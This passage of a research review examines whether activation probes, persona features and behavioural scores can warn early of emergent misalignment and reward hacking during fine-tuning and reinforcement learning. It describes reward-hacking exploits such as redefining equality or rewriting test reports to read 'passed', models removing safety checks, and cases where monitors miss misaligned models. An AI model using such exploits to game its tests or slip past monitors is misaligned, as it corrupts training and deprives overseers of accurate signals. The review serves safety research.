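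The result also doesn't show that the monitor measures seven separate traits, since a version that used only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. A single pattern, in which a model becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking during fine-tuning, accounts for 78.6% of the variation in trait scores between the calibration runs. But how far a run has moved along this pattern is not enough to predict its misalignment rate. Two Llama runs had moved equally far, yet one had a rate of 4.0% and the other 29.2%.

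### The alarm usually comes with the behaviour

In 24 of the 36 test runs, the measured misalignment rate rose above 6%. The monitor's alarm came before that point in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, and alarms ranged from 20 steps early to 10 steps late. The longest average lead was 10 steps, for Llama on risky financial advice. Since the checkpoints were 10 steps apart, the study could not detect a shorter lead. Nghiem and colleagues therefore consider the monitor useful for screening checkpoints but not for consistent advance warning.

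All five false alarms occurred at checkpoints from runs that later became dangerous, and the researchers interpret them as early warnings. Noise in the 72-question test could also explain them.

A median lead of zero is expected, because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regressor to each checkpoint's current misalignment rate. To forecast final misalignment, they would have to fit it to the rate at the end of the run. Their data seem to contain everything needed for this and for the direct comparison of early and final activations.

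But the existing test runs would make such a forecast too easy. Every model trained on financial advice or misinformation became dangerous, and every model trained on number sequences stayed safe. An early probe could predict the outcome perfectly just by detecting which dataset the model was learning from, and anyone with access to the data could do the same without a probe. A fair test needs runs that use the same dataset but end differently, for example because of different seeds or learning rates.

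### Harmless runs and other hard cases

Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, so a monitor has to distinguish dangerous changes from ordinary ones. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with the sports stories. They paired each reckless story with a safety-conscious one that GPT-4o wrote for the same prompt. They then trained each of the four models separately on each version, using three seeds, for a total of 24 runs.

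The reckless stories led to misalignment rates between 7.4 and 26.4%, depending on the model, while the safe ones never led to more than 0.5% on average. In Llama, the safe stories moved the trait scores 72% as far as the reckless ones did, but the predicted misalignment rate was only 21% as high. The monitor's predictions therefore depended on more than how far the scores moved. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints overall, but 4 of 8 for Qwen.

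Larger changes to the training set-up caused more trouble. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The researchers also applied the random-forest monitors to full fine-tuning, to larger models and to models that were already misaligned at the start:

| What differs from the calibration runs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
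| Larger model: Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% |
| Larger model: Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100% | 0% |

Under full fine-tuning, the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its alarm threshold was too high. The trait scores levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the regressor consistently predicted rates that were too low. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers chose that value using the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have. For the larger Qwen model, refitting the regressor on runs of that same model reduced the misses from 100% to 16.4%.

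The monitor failed most seriously on models that started out misaligned. It never raised an alarm for them, probably because it measures change from the starting point and these models had little room to become more misaligned. After recalibration, it flagged every checkpoint when the danger threshold was 15% or lower. The best compromise, a threshold of 22%, still produced 21% misses and 10% false alarms. A developer who continues training a model of unknown history therefore can't rely on this kind of monitor, even if it worked well on clean starting models.

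### A signal in the weights that did not hold up

Earlier work by Edward Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in a LoRA adapter's weights during training that produced misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether such transitions reliably accompany the behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and measured how sharply the adapter's weights *v* changed direction at each step *t*:

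turn at step *t* = cos(v_(t+5) − v_t, v_(t−5) − v_t).

The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line, 0 if they turn at a right angle, and +1 if they reverse. Rao and colleagues saw a sudden turn at about step 200 in the first phase but nothing similar in the later phases. The turns did not consistently match changes in misaligned behaviour. Even if they were a reliable warning, they would be detected at least five steps late, because the formula uses weights from five steps ahead.

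In the same study, a difference in answer length distorted a behavioural result. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model, and a second round of risky advice no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. Answer length could also shift a model's activations, so harmless control data should match the harmful data in length as well as topic. The detailed results come from one base model, so they are better evidence that these signals can fail than that they usually fail.

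### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Nghiem and colleagues chose their traits in advance, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of the pretrained model, then ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on incorrect data. They ranked the features by how much their activation had risen and kept the top 1,000 as candidates.

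The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o to find out which of these features affected behaviour. They then selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on prompts in which users ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main set, although the researchers had used nine of those models to select the feature.

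In the mixed-data experiment described earlier, misaligned answers first appeared when incorrect examples made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for insecure code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

That experiment varied the share of incorrect data, not the training step, so it doesn't show that the feature gives an earlier warning during training. A model halfway through training on entirely incorrect data might resemble one that has finished training on data with a small share of incorrect examples. Applying the feature to saved checkpoints would test this.

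Another OpenAI experiment supports the idea that the feature can reveal a problem that the main test misses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats its tests. The resulting model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that didn't cheat. A wider set of behavioural tests would also have caught the problem, because the model more often gave confident answers that would have required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that stood in the way of its task.

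Fine-tuning on human-written data, some of it harmless, produced a mixture of incoherent and misaligned answers without activating the feature much, so an alarm based on this feature alone would have missed them. Wang and colleagues think these answers reflect a different effect, in which garbled answers sometimes happen to be harmful.

Developers would also want to find problems they haven't thought to test for. When the researchers ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature and three related to sarcasm were still among the top 100, a list short enough for a person to inspect. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and the fine-tuning was brief. They warn that longer and more varied post-training might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two versions of a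 model. They tested the method on experimental fine-tunes, so it is unclear how well it would work on successive checkpoints of a model being trained for release.

### Activations from before fine-tuning

The earliest possible reading is taken before fine-tuning begins. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, used directions for character traits to monitor, predict and reduce the changes that fine-tuning causes. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt its "evil" direction from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers and used it as a baseline. It missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. That comparison tests only how well the direction detects misalignment at the current checkpoint, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts a trait shift before training.

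In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to a forecast from early activations. They studied which questions a misaligned model would answer badly, since the damage varies greatly between questions. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on narrow harmful data, sampled at least 50 answers to each question, and averaged the answers' harmlessness scores. The questions came from a set of 320 about harmful topics and a set of 1,414 that ordinary users might ask.

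For each question, the researchers also recorded the prompt's activations *a* in the model before fine-tuning. They projected these onto 150 randomly chosen directions d_j and squared the results:

x_j = (a · d_j)².

A lasso regression, which sets many of its weights to zero, then predicted the later harmlessness score from the 150 values. In cross-validation it explained between 20% and 50% of the variation across questions, both with activations from the chat model that the researchers fine-tuned and with activations from the earlier pretrained model.

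Here the activations were read at an earlier training step than the outcome, and they seem to contain more information than the early model's behaviour. The pretrained model's score on a question had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the misaligned model's score, which corresponds to only 9% of the variation. But the regression was fitted to the finished model's scores on other questions, so nobody could have used it before that model existed. The method might work as a forecast if a regression fitted on one run also predicts the scores in another. The activations may also reveal little more than each question's topic.

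Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the prediction with activations from the fine-tuned model. Doing so would allow a direct comparison on individual questions, using the same labels and method, but it would not show which runs produce misaligned models.

Their results on training loss help explain why it was a poor signal for Nghiem and colleagues. When they trained one model on one dataset, misalignment usually rose as the loss fell, and changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. Loss can therefore track misalignment within one recipe, but it is harder to use in a monitor that has to work across datasets, because a low loss on harmful advice has different implications for alignment than a low loss on school mathematics.

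### Forecasts from the training data

A forecast can use the training data instead of the model's activations. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a specific failure, such as sycophancy or deception. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The researchers measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted a failure as having emerged if the model gave the misaligned answer significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would cause.

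Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure, as rated by a language model that has inspected the data;
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, as a sign of broad corruption;
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

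On 426 held-out test cases with stronger models and new datasets, the forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, while language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The forecaster's mean squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%, which is roughly the share of failures that emerged. The forecasts are useful but far from precise, and were right 69.7% of the time on a test set balanced between the two outcomes.

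The model's own earlier answers were poor predictors on their own, with an AUROC of 0.410, slightly worse than guessing. Models with more misaligned answers at the start were somewhat less likely to get significantly worse, possibly because they had less room to do so. Chen and colleagues call this measurement a "probe", but it doesn't use activations, so the low score is not evidence against probing the starting model's internals.

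Chen and colleagues mention concurrent work that uses model internals. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) averages a model's representations of the candidate training data, then injects the result into the model before it is trained on that data to see how its behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues couldn't run this method on much of their test set because the models were proprietary, so it remains unknown whether using activations would give better predictions than reading the data carefully.

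The score of 0.801 is also not directly comparable with the trait monitor's 0.989, because it comes from a much harder task. Chen and colleagues predict the result of a run that hasn't started, for models and data that the forecaster has never seen, while Nghiem and colleagues estimate the current state of a checkpoint.

### Behavioural warnings during training

Some changes in a model's answers may warn of later malicious behaviour. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on medical and mathematical data with no flaws, mild flaws or strong flaws, six runs in all. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had GPT-4.1-mini score answers for hallucination (made-up facts) and malice. In the medical runs with flawed data, hallucination rose almost immediately and malice followed. In the mathematical runs, hallucination also rose, but malice stayed close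 to zero.

The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* reports that hallucination began to rise about 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 training steps, before malice in medical data. This doesn't fit the study's other figures. Its slides put the onset of malice at steps 14 to 16, and the scores had already reached 31 and 47 out of 100 by step 20. Hallucination began to rise at around step 2, so it can't have led malice by much more than 14 steps, or 7 checkpoints. It still seems to have risen first.

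Hallucination is also a poor guide to which runs will become malicious. It rose in all four runs with flawed data, but only the two medical runs turned malicious to any real extent, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false for the other two. A developer might still want to stop a run that makes a model invent facts, even if the model wouldn't become malicious.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* compared when models became misaligned with when they learned the intended task, writing insecure code. For each run that became misaligned, it identified the last checkpoint at which the model was no more misaligned than its secure-code twin, within statistical error. This checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and by then the models had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75–100%). The paper recommends stopping training at this checkpoint, which keeps most of the skill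 and avoids the misalignment.

Task progress can't predict whether a run will become misaligned, because the average covers only the runs that did. The 93% may also be somewhat too high, because a model can get slightly worse before the difference becomes statistically significant. A less sensitive test would make the last safe checkpoint look later.

When given prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, but the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned model. At least part of Qwen3-235B's misalignment was therefore already present at a checkpoint that had passed the ordinary test. An activation probe at that checkpoint could in principle have given an early warning, but the study measured only behaviour.

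## Evidence from reinforcement learning runs that end in reward hacking

In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers supplied the data that led to the harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it has to find a way of cheating before the reward can strengthen it. That could leave more time for a warning if cheating depends on abilities the model has to learn first. Beigi and colleagues tested this idea. Their best signal rose about 40 training steps before frequent hacking and identified checkpoints where hacking was about to start. But the signal was based on the model's written answers, and they made no comparable forecast from its activations.

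### Flawed tests and three measures

Beigi and colleagues trained seven open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo families) on programming problems. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The reward came from automatic tests with known flaws, and a separate, correct evaluation checked whether the solutions worked. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the correct evaluation.

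The tests had the same three flaws as those in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which describes them. A solution can redefine equality so that every comparison with the expected answer is true. It can also exit with the success code before the tests check anything, or alter the test report so that the outcome reads "passed".

The researchers looked for three abilities that deliberate hacking seems to require: judging whether a solution does the intended task, predicting whether it would pass flawed tests, and explaining how it could pass them without doing the task. They call the combination PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title.

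They measured each ability in three ways. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the reasoning the model wrote before its solution, on a scale from 0 to 5. The same two models also graded its answers to questions about a fixed set of problems and solutions, the prompted self-assessment described earlier. The third measure used directions in the model's activations just before it answered those questions. In a sample of 600 graded texts, the two graders agreed 94% of the time on whether a grade reached 4, and human raters agreed with them 92% of the time.

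### What appeared before the hacking

The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86% during training. On the correct evaluation it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then collapsed to 12%. Hacking rose over the last 60 steps and levelled off near 65%. All three abilities passed their thresholds well before that:

| Ability | Step, from activations | Step, from written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a solution does the task | 22 | 27 |
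| Predicting whether flawed tests accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking began at about step 164, some 60 steps after the last of the abilities appeared. About a third of the exploit explanations that the model gave in answer to the questions were missing from its own reasoning.

The first ability's lead of 137 steps is less impressive than it looks, because graders gave a 4 to any clear assessment of whether the solution did the task, right or wrong, and were told not to use test results. At step 40, after this ability had passed its threshold, the model still treated 82% of a fixed set of hacked solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the output was wrong. The ability that appeared at step 27 was therefore probably a habit of giving definite verdicts,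 and the model learned to recognise hacks later.

### A forecast from written answers

For the forecast, Beigi and colleagues combined the three grades into one score. They took a fixed set of hacked solutions and calculated

score = hacked solutions for which all three grades are at least 4 / all hacked solutions in the set.

Suppose the set has 100 solutions, and the model gets a grade of 4 or more for judging the task on 70 of them, predicting the tests on 50, and explaining the exploit on 30. The score can't exceed 0.30, however good the other two grades are, so it depends mostly on the ability that develops last.

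This score gave the 40-step lead described earlier. The higher it was, the sooner sustained hacking began: within about 20 steps at a score of 0.55, within about 40 steps at 0.35, and after more than 60 steps at 0.15.

To check that the score adds something to the current hacking rate, the researchers sorted 200 checkpoints from before the onset by their score and by how often they already hacked. They then looked up the hacking rate 20 steps later:

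| Score now | Under 5% hacking now | In between | 15–30% hacking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack 37% of the time, compared with 25% for checkpoints that already hacked fairly often but had a low score. The score therefore added information beyond the current hacking rate. *SimHack* (2026), which forecasts hacking before a run starts, likewise found that the starting model's hacking rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over.

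The grid's main weakness is that it controls for current behaviour but not for training step. On average, hacking began to rise at around step 140. A checkpoint from step 60 and one from step 140 may both hack in under 5% of their answers, but only the second is close to the onset. The second also has the higher score, because the score rises throughout training. Sorting the checkpoints that rarely hack by step number might therefore separate them as well as the score does. Comparing different runs at the same step would be needed to rule this out.

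It is also unclear how much independent evidence the 200 checkpoints contain, because Beigi and colleagues give the number of checkpoints in this sample but not the number of runs. An average run has fewer than 164 steps before the onset, so the sample must include at least two runs, and the researchers refer to curves averaged over runs. If each run contributed a checkpoint every 10 steps, there would be about 12 runs. With a correlation of 0.9 between checkpoints of the same run, the formula given earlier puts the effective number of cases at about 14. If two runs contributed 100 checkpoints each, the effective number would be about 2. The pattern in the grid is regular enough to describe these runs convincingly, but the exact percentages could change a lot in new runs.

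The 40-step lead is similarly limited because the researchers read it off the averaged curves, which can't show how much the lead varies from run to run. They call the alarm threshold of 0.35 descriptive, meaning they used it to summarise the curves they had. The order holds at nearby thresholds, but this doesn't give a false alarm rate. To measure that, they would have to fix the threshold and apply it to new runs, including some without reward hacking.

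Their comparison of models offers a rough check on the alarm. The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished training with a score of only 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, so the alarm would correctly not have gone off. But one model that rarely hacked is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms, and its small size alone would have predicted the result. Among the larger models, the score was a poorer guide to how much each one hacked. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with a score of 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time, while the chat version of Llama 3 8B had a higher score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that Llama's safety training partly suppressed the hacking without removing the ability.

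A developer would also need to know the possible hacks in advance, since the score requires a set of hacked solutions to ask about. Beigi and colleagues had such a set because they had planted the flaws themselves. An unforeseen exploit might not raise the score.

### What happened when the reward changed

Beigi and colleagues also copied the model at about step 180, when its score was 0.74 and it hacked 40% of the time, and continued training the copies with different rewards. They didn't tell the model about any change.

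In three copies, they repaired two of the flaws and left one. Hacking moved to the remaining flaw, which accounted for 85 to 91% of all hacks in each copy, and total hacking stayed high. The model's written explanations of that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more often. This lead is shorter than the original 40 steps, but the model was already hacking when the reward changed.

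The researchers trained another copy of the model on the correct evaluation. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while its score stayed close to 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking passed the 25% threshold again within 22 steps.

Another copy, trained with random rewards, also hacked rarely (4 to 7% of the time), but its score fell to about 0.15 over 70 steps. Two models with similarly low hacking rates could therefore have very different scores.

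All the copies had identical weights at step 180, yet some kept hacking at a high rate and one almost stopped. Predicting the final hacking rate from any reading at that step would therefore also have required knowing which reward came next. The score is better understood as a measure of how readily the model could hack if the reward allowed it.

The copy trained on correct rewards is also the best example so far of a model whose behaviour looks fine while another measurement still shows a warning sign. But that measurement came from the late checkpoint. The score was still 0.71 at the end of the comparison, so a developer who asked the finished model the same questions would have seen the warning sign without keeping any earlier copy.

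Beigi and colleagues report that hacking took 164 steps to become established the first time and 22 steps after the switch, which they call a 7.5-fold acceleration. Most of the difference arises because the 164 steps include the long period before the model found the exploits. If the rise began near step 140, hacking took about 24 steps to reach the threshold the first time, almost the same as after the switch.

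A better check of the score would be to put the copy trained on random rewards back on the flawed tests as well. If a low score means that the model has lost part of the ability, hacking should return more slowly in that copy than in the one that scored 0.73. The researchers restored the flawed tests only after training on correct rewards, so they had no low-scoring model for comparison.

### The activation directions

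The activation measure is the part of the study closest to an early probe. Beigi and colleagues fitted the step-200 directions, one for each ability, to the grades of the written answers. On examples left out of the fit, the directions separated high from low grades with an AUROC of 0.86 for judging the task, 0.90 for predicting the tests and 0.85 for explaining the exploit. When the researchers held out a whole type of exploit, the figures were still 0.82, 0.86 and 0.81. Probes fitted to shuffled labels did little better than chance.

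These figures measure how well the activations predict the grade of the answer the model is about to write. The researchers used only the written answers to predict hacking at a later training step, so the figures don't show how well the activations would predict it.

The directions also passed their thresholds 4 to 7 steps before the written answers did. The researchers interpret this as the internal representation coming first, which is plausible because the model has to compute an answer before writing it. But the two measures use different scales, so a gap of a few steps could easily come from where the thresholds lie. Directions from step 200 also couldn't have given a warning in the same run.

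The directions affect behaviour. Beigi and colleagues found that adding all three to the activations increased hacking, and that removing them cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or a direction for coding success. Removing the three directions lowered accuracy only from 61% to 59% on coding tasks that had no flawed test to exploit, while removing the coding-success direction lowered it to 44%.

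Removing the directions didn't turn hacks into good solutions, though. Ordinary failures became more common, and the model wrote fewer solutions that partly did the task and passed the flawed tests. The researchers therefore conclude that the directions influence how the model responds to being tested, and they don't recommend removing them as a remedy.

Researchers could use training runs like these for the direct comparison described earlier. Prompted self-assessment at the early step would be a hard baseline to beat, because it already forecasts well and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

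### Does the score predict misalignment outside coding?

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues also asked the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to study emergent misalignment, none of which involve code. The coding score accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers across checkpoints, and it began to rise about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did.

The researchers acknowledge that the two quantities could be correlated only because both grow during training. They argue that this is less likely because the score rises first, but an unrelated quantity can also rise first. Comparing runs would again give stronger evidence, particularly if some runs learned to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways.

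Some RL runs seem to produce reward hacking without egregious misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports this result in its title and contrasts it with a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which hacking in real production environments led to strong and consistent misalignment, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The link between hacking and wider misalignment therefore depends on the training set-up, so a correct warning of one may be a false alarm for the other.

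### Detecting hacking in trained models

Activation probes have a better record at a different task, recognising a hack while a trained model is producing it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes such probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Its researchers found a direction that accompanies hacking by computing the difference between mean activations on simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represents, they searched internet text for passages that activate it strongly. One passage described computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task.

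The researchers studied Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open models, on three common tests of AI agents. They found hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts. In some of these, the model copied a solution it remembered after being told to solve the problem itself. Goodfire reports that the probes catch hacks that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning, and that the probes work well beyond the examples used to build them. A developer could use them to stop an attempt in progress or to find faulty training tasks.

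Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a more elaborate detector. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3 7B on examples of reward hacking, and trained a second version of each on ordinary instructions. Although the subject is reward hacking, the models learned it by imitation and not through reinforcement learning. Sparse autoencoders then turned each model's activations into features, and a logistic regression at each layer estimated whether a token came from the hacking version. The final score is an average over tokens and layers:

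P(hack) = mean over layers of (mean over tokens of p),

where *p* is the estimate for one token at one layer. If a two-layer monitor averages 0.8 over an answer's tokens in one layer and 0.4 in the other, the answer scores 0.6, which is above the alarm threshold of 0.5.

To test the detector on unfamiliar models, the researchers fine-tuned further versions on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgment of each answer, using F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that are caught. A perfect detector scores 1:

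| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The scores are high, but F1 depends on how common hacking is. If 90% of a model's answers were hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would reach an F1 of 0.947. The labels used for fitting are also crude. Every token from the hacking version was labelled as a hack, even in an honest answer, so the detector may partly respond to the style of the fine-tuning data.

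Wilhelm and colleagues report that the signal often appears early in a response. In Llama it was strongest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. The weights don't change during a response, so this timing is no evidence of what the signal would have been at an earlier checkpoint.

Detecting reward hacking and forecasting it require different kinds of signal. Suppose a model hacks in 1% of its attempts at step 100 and in 65% at step 200. A perfect detector at step 100 would flag exactly that 1%, which wouldn't help predict the increase unless the rate was already rising. A forecaster at step 100 needs something that differs between a model that will soon hack and one that won't, even while both are solving problems honestly. Beigi and colleagues try to find such a difference with their questions about other people's hacks.

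A detector could still help with forecasting by finding the first few hacks in a run. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out that a precise estimate of a very low hacking rate could help developers judge whether a run is safe. But many different texts can produce a hack, so an estimate may miss the most likely ones and come out far too low.

Probes that take little compute could scan every attempt during training, but false alarms become a serious problem when hacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 attempts were hacks, a detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts would catch 9 hacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. If half of the attempts were hacks, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Good results on models that hack constantly are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would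 work near the beginning of a run.

Some hacks can be found without a probe. The three exploits in Beigi and colleagues' study leave recognisable traces in the code, and a text search would find many of them with very little computation. Probes are more useful when a hack looks like honest work or when there is no reliable way to check the answer.

Goodfire's method computes the direction from artificial examples, so a researcher studying checkpoints could recompute it at every step without waiting for the model to hack or using labels from step 200. It is still unknown whether the direction means anything before a model has begun to hack.

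### Planning in a puzzle-solving agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared an internal ability with the matching behaviour throughout early training in a much smaller system, an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned only from rewards, without a built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance.

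The researchers suspected that the agent planned anyway, and fitted linear probes for two properties of each square on the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. In the finished agent's middle layer, probes given a three-by-three patch of activations reached F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.94 for the four push directions. Probes given only the same patch of the board reached 0.40 to 0.42.

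The researchers could also make the agent take a longer route than it normally would by adding the probes' directions to its activations. This worked in 90 to 99% of attempts for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56 to 81% for the route of a box. Random directions worked at most about a third of the time.

To see when planning developed, Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million of 250 million, and fitted new probes at each one. As a behavioural sign of planning, they counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent solved when it had to stand still for five steps before its first move. An agent that plans can use this time to improve its plan.

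The probes' scores and the agent's benefit from waiting rose over the same part of training and were strongly correlated across checkpoints. The agent benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans fairly well. Its ability to improve a plan while waiting, also measured with the probes, appeared at a similar point. These results do not establish that the internal plans came first.

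The choice of labels would make such a lead hard to find. The probes predict the agent's own future moves, so the researchers had to collect new labels at every checkpoint as its behaviour changed. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and has no plan for a probe to detect. As the agent improves, its moves become more regular and easier to predict, so a rising probe score may partly reflect this change in behaviour. Beigi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same solutions at every checkpoint.

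After 50 million moves, the probes still scored somewhat lower than they did on the finished agent. The final model was better for reading the agent's plans, and the early checkpoints were mainly useful for finding out when those plans developed.

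## Does the early signal cause the later behaviour, or reflect it?

The probe scores in the Sokoban agent may have risen partly because its moves became more regular. This would be reverse causation, with behaviour that is already present producing the internal signal that seems to predict it. A developer who only wants timely warning may not need to know the direction of causation, but it matters to anyone who hopes to prevent the behaviour by suppressing the signal, or who expects the signal to work under a different training recipe.

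### How behaviour can produce the signal

One way the signal can reflect the behaviour is through the text the model writes. A model's activations depend on every token it has processed, including its own output. If researchers average activations over a model's answers, the score of a probe for malice may rise because the answers contain more malicious words. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this when looking for directions in Qwen2.5 14B's activations. The model wrote each response once. Nadaf then ran that response through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The response tokens were identical both times, so any difference in their activations came from the description.

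The behaviour can also be present but too rare to see. As noted earlier, a small test can easily miss behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers, and it takes 299 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it. Suppose researchers sample 100 answers at each of four checkpoints while the true rate climbs (the rates are invented):

| Training step | True rate | Chance that the test misses it | Chance that the test first catches it here |
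|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 74% | 23% |
| 60 | 1% | 37% | 42% |
| 80 | 3% | 5% | 23% |

If a probe responded to the behaviour at step 20 but nobody detected the behaviour until step 60, the probe's signal would most likely seem to come 40 steps earlier, even though the two began together. A signal that seems to precede the behaviour may therefore precede only its detection.

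A finer measure of behaviour reduces this problem. For each test question, Nadaf fixed one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and calculated

margin = mean log-probability of the misaligned answers − mean log-probability of the aligned ones.

The margin can change even when every sampled answer is harmless, but it covers only the chosen answers. It also rose on average when Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code presented as teaching material, so a higher margin does not always mean that the model has become dangerous. Still, researchers should compare a probe that seems to precede a behaviour with a measure like this as well as with sampled answers.

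Reinforcement learning can link the signal and the behaviour in a third way, through the reward. Suppose a model happens to find a reward hack in one attempt out of a thousand. The hack earns a high reward, so the update makes both the hack and the internal activity that accompanied it more likely. The behaviour has then strengthened the signal, and the stronger signal may in turn make the next hack more likely. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such feedback loop, because the model's own answers do not affect the examples it trains on.

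### What the usual remedies leave open

Using the same inputs at every checkpoint, as Beigi and colleagues did with their fixed set of solutions, prevents changes in the model's own text from affecting the probe's reading. Rewarded hacks can still affect it, because training on them has already changed the weights that process those inputs. Measuring the outcome some time after the reading rules out the later behaviour as a cause of the reading, but rare hacks before the reading could have caused both. Comparing checkpoints with the same current hacking rate addresses this problem only to the extent that the test can measure that rate accurately.

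Economists have long faced the same problem with series such as prices and wages. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a definition based on prediction: one series causes another if its past improves the best forecast that all other available information allows. For a behaviour *b* and a probe score *z*, the simplest test is a pair of cross-lagged equations, in which each variable depends on the past of both:

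b_t = a·b_(t−1) + c·z_(t−1) + error

z_t = d·z_(t−1) + f·b_(t−1) + error

If *c* is nonzero, the probe score helps predict behaviour beyond what past behaviour predicts. If *f* is nonzero, behaviour helps predict the probe score, as reverse causation would imply. If both are nonzero, there is feedback, as one would expect from the loop in reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues' grid of scores and hacking rates is a rough version of the first equation only.

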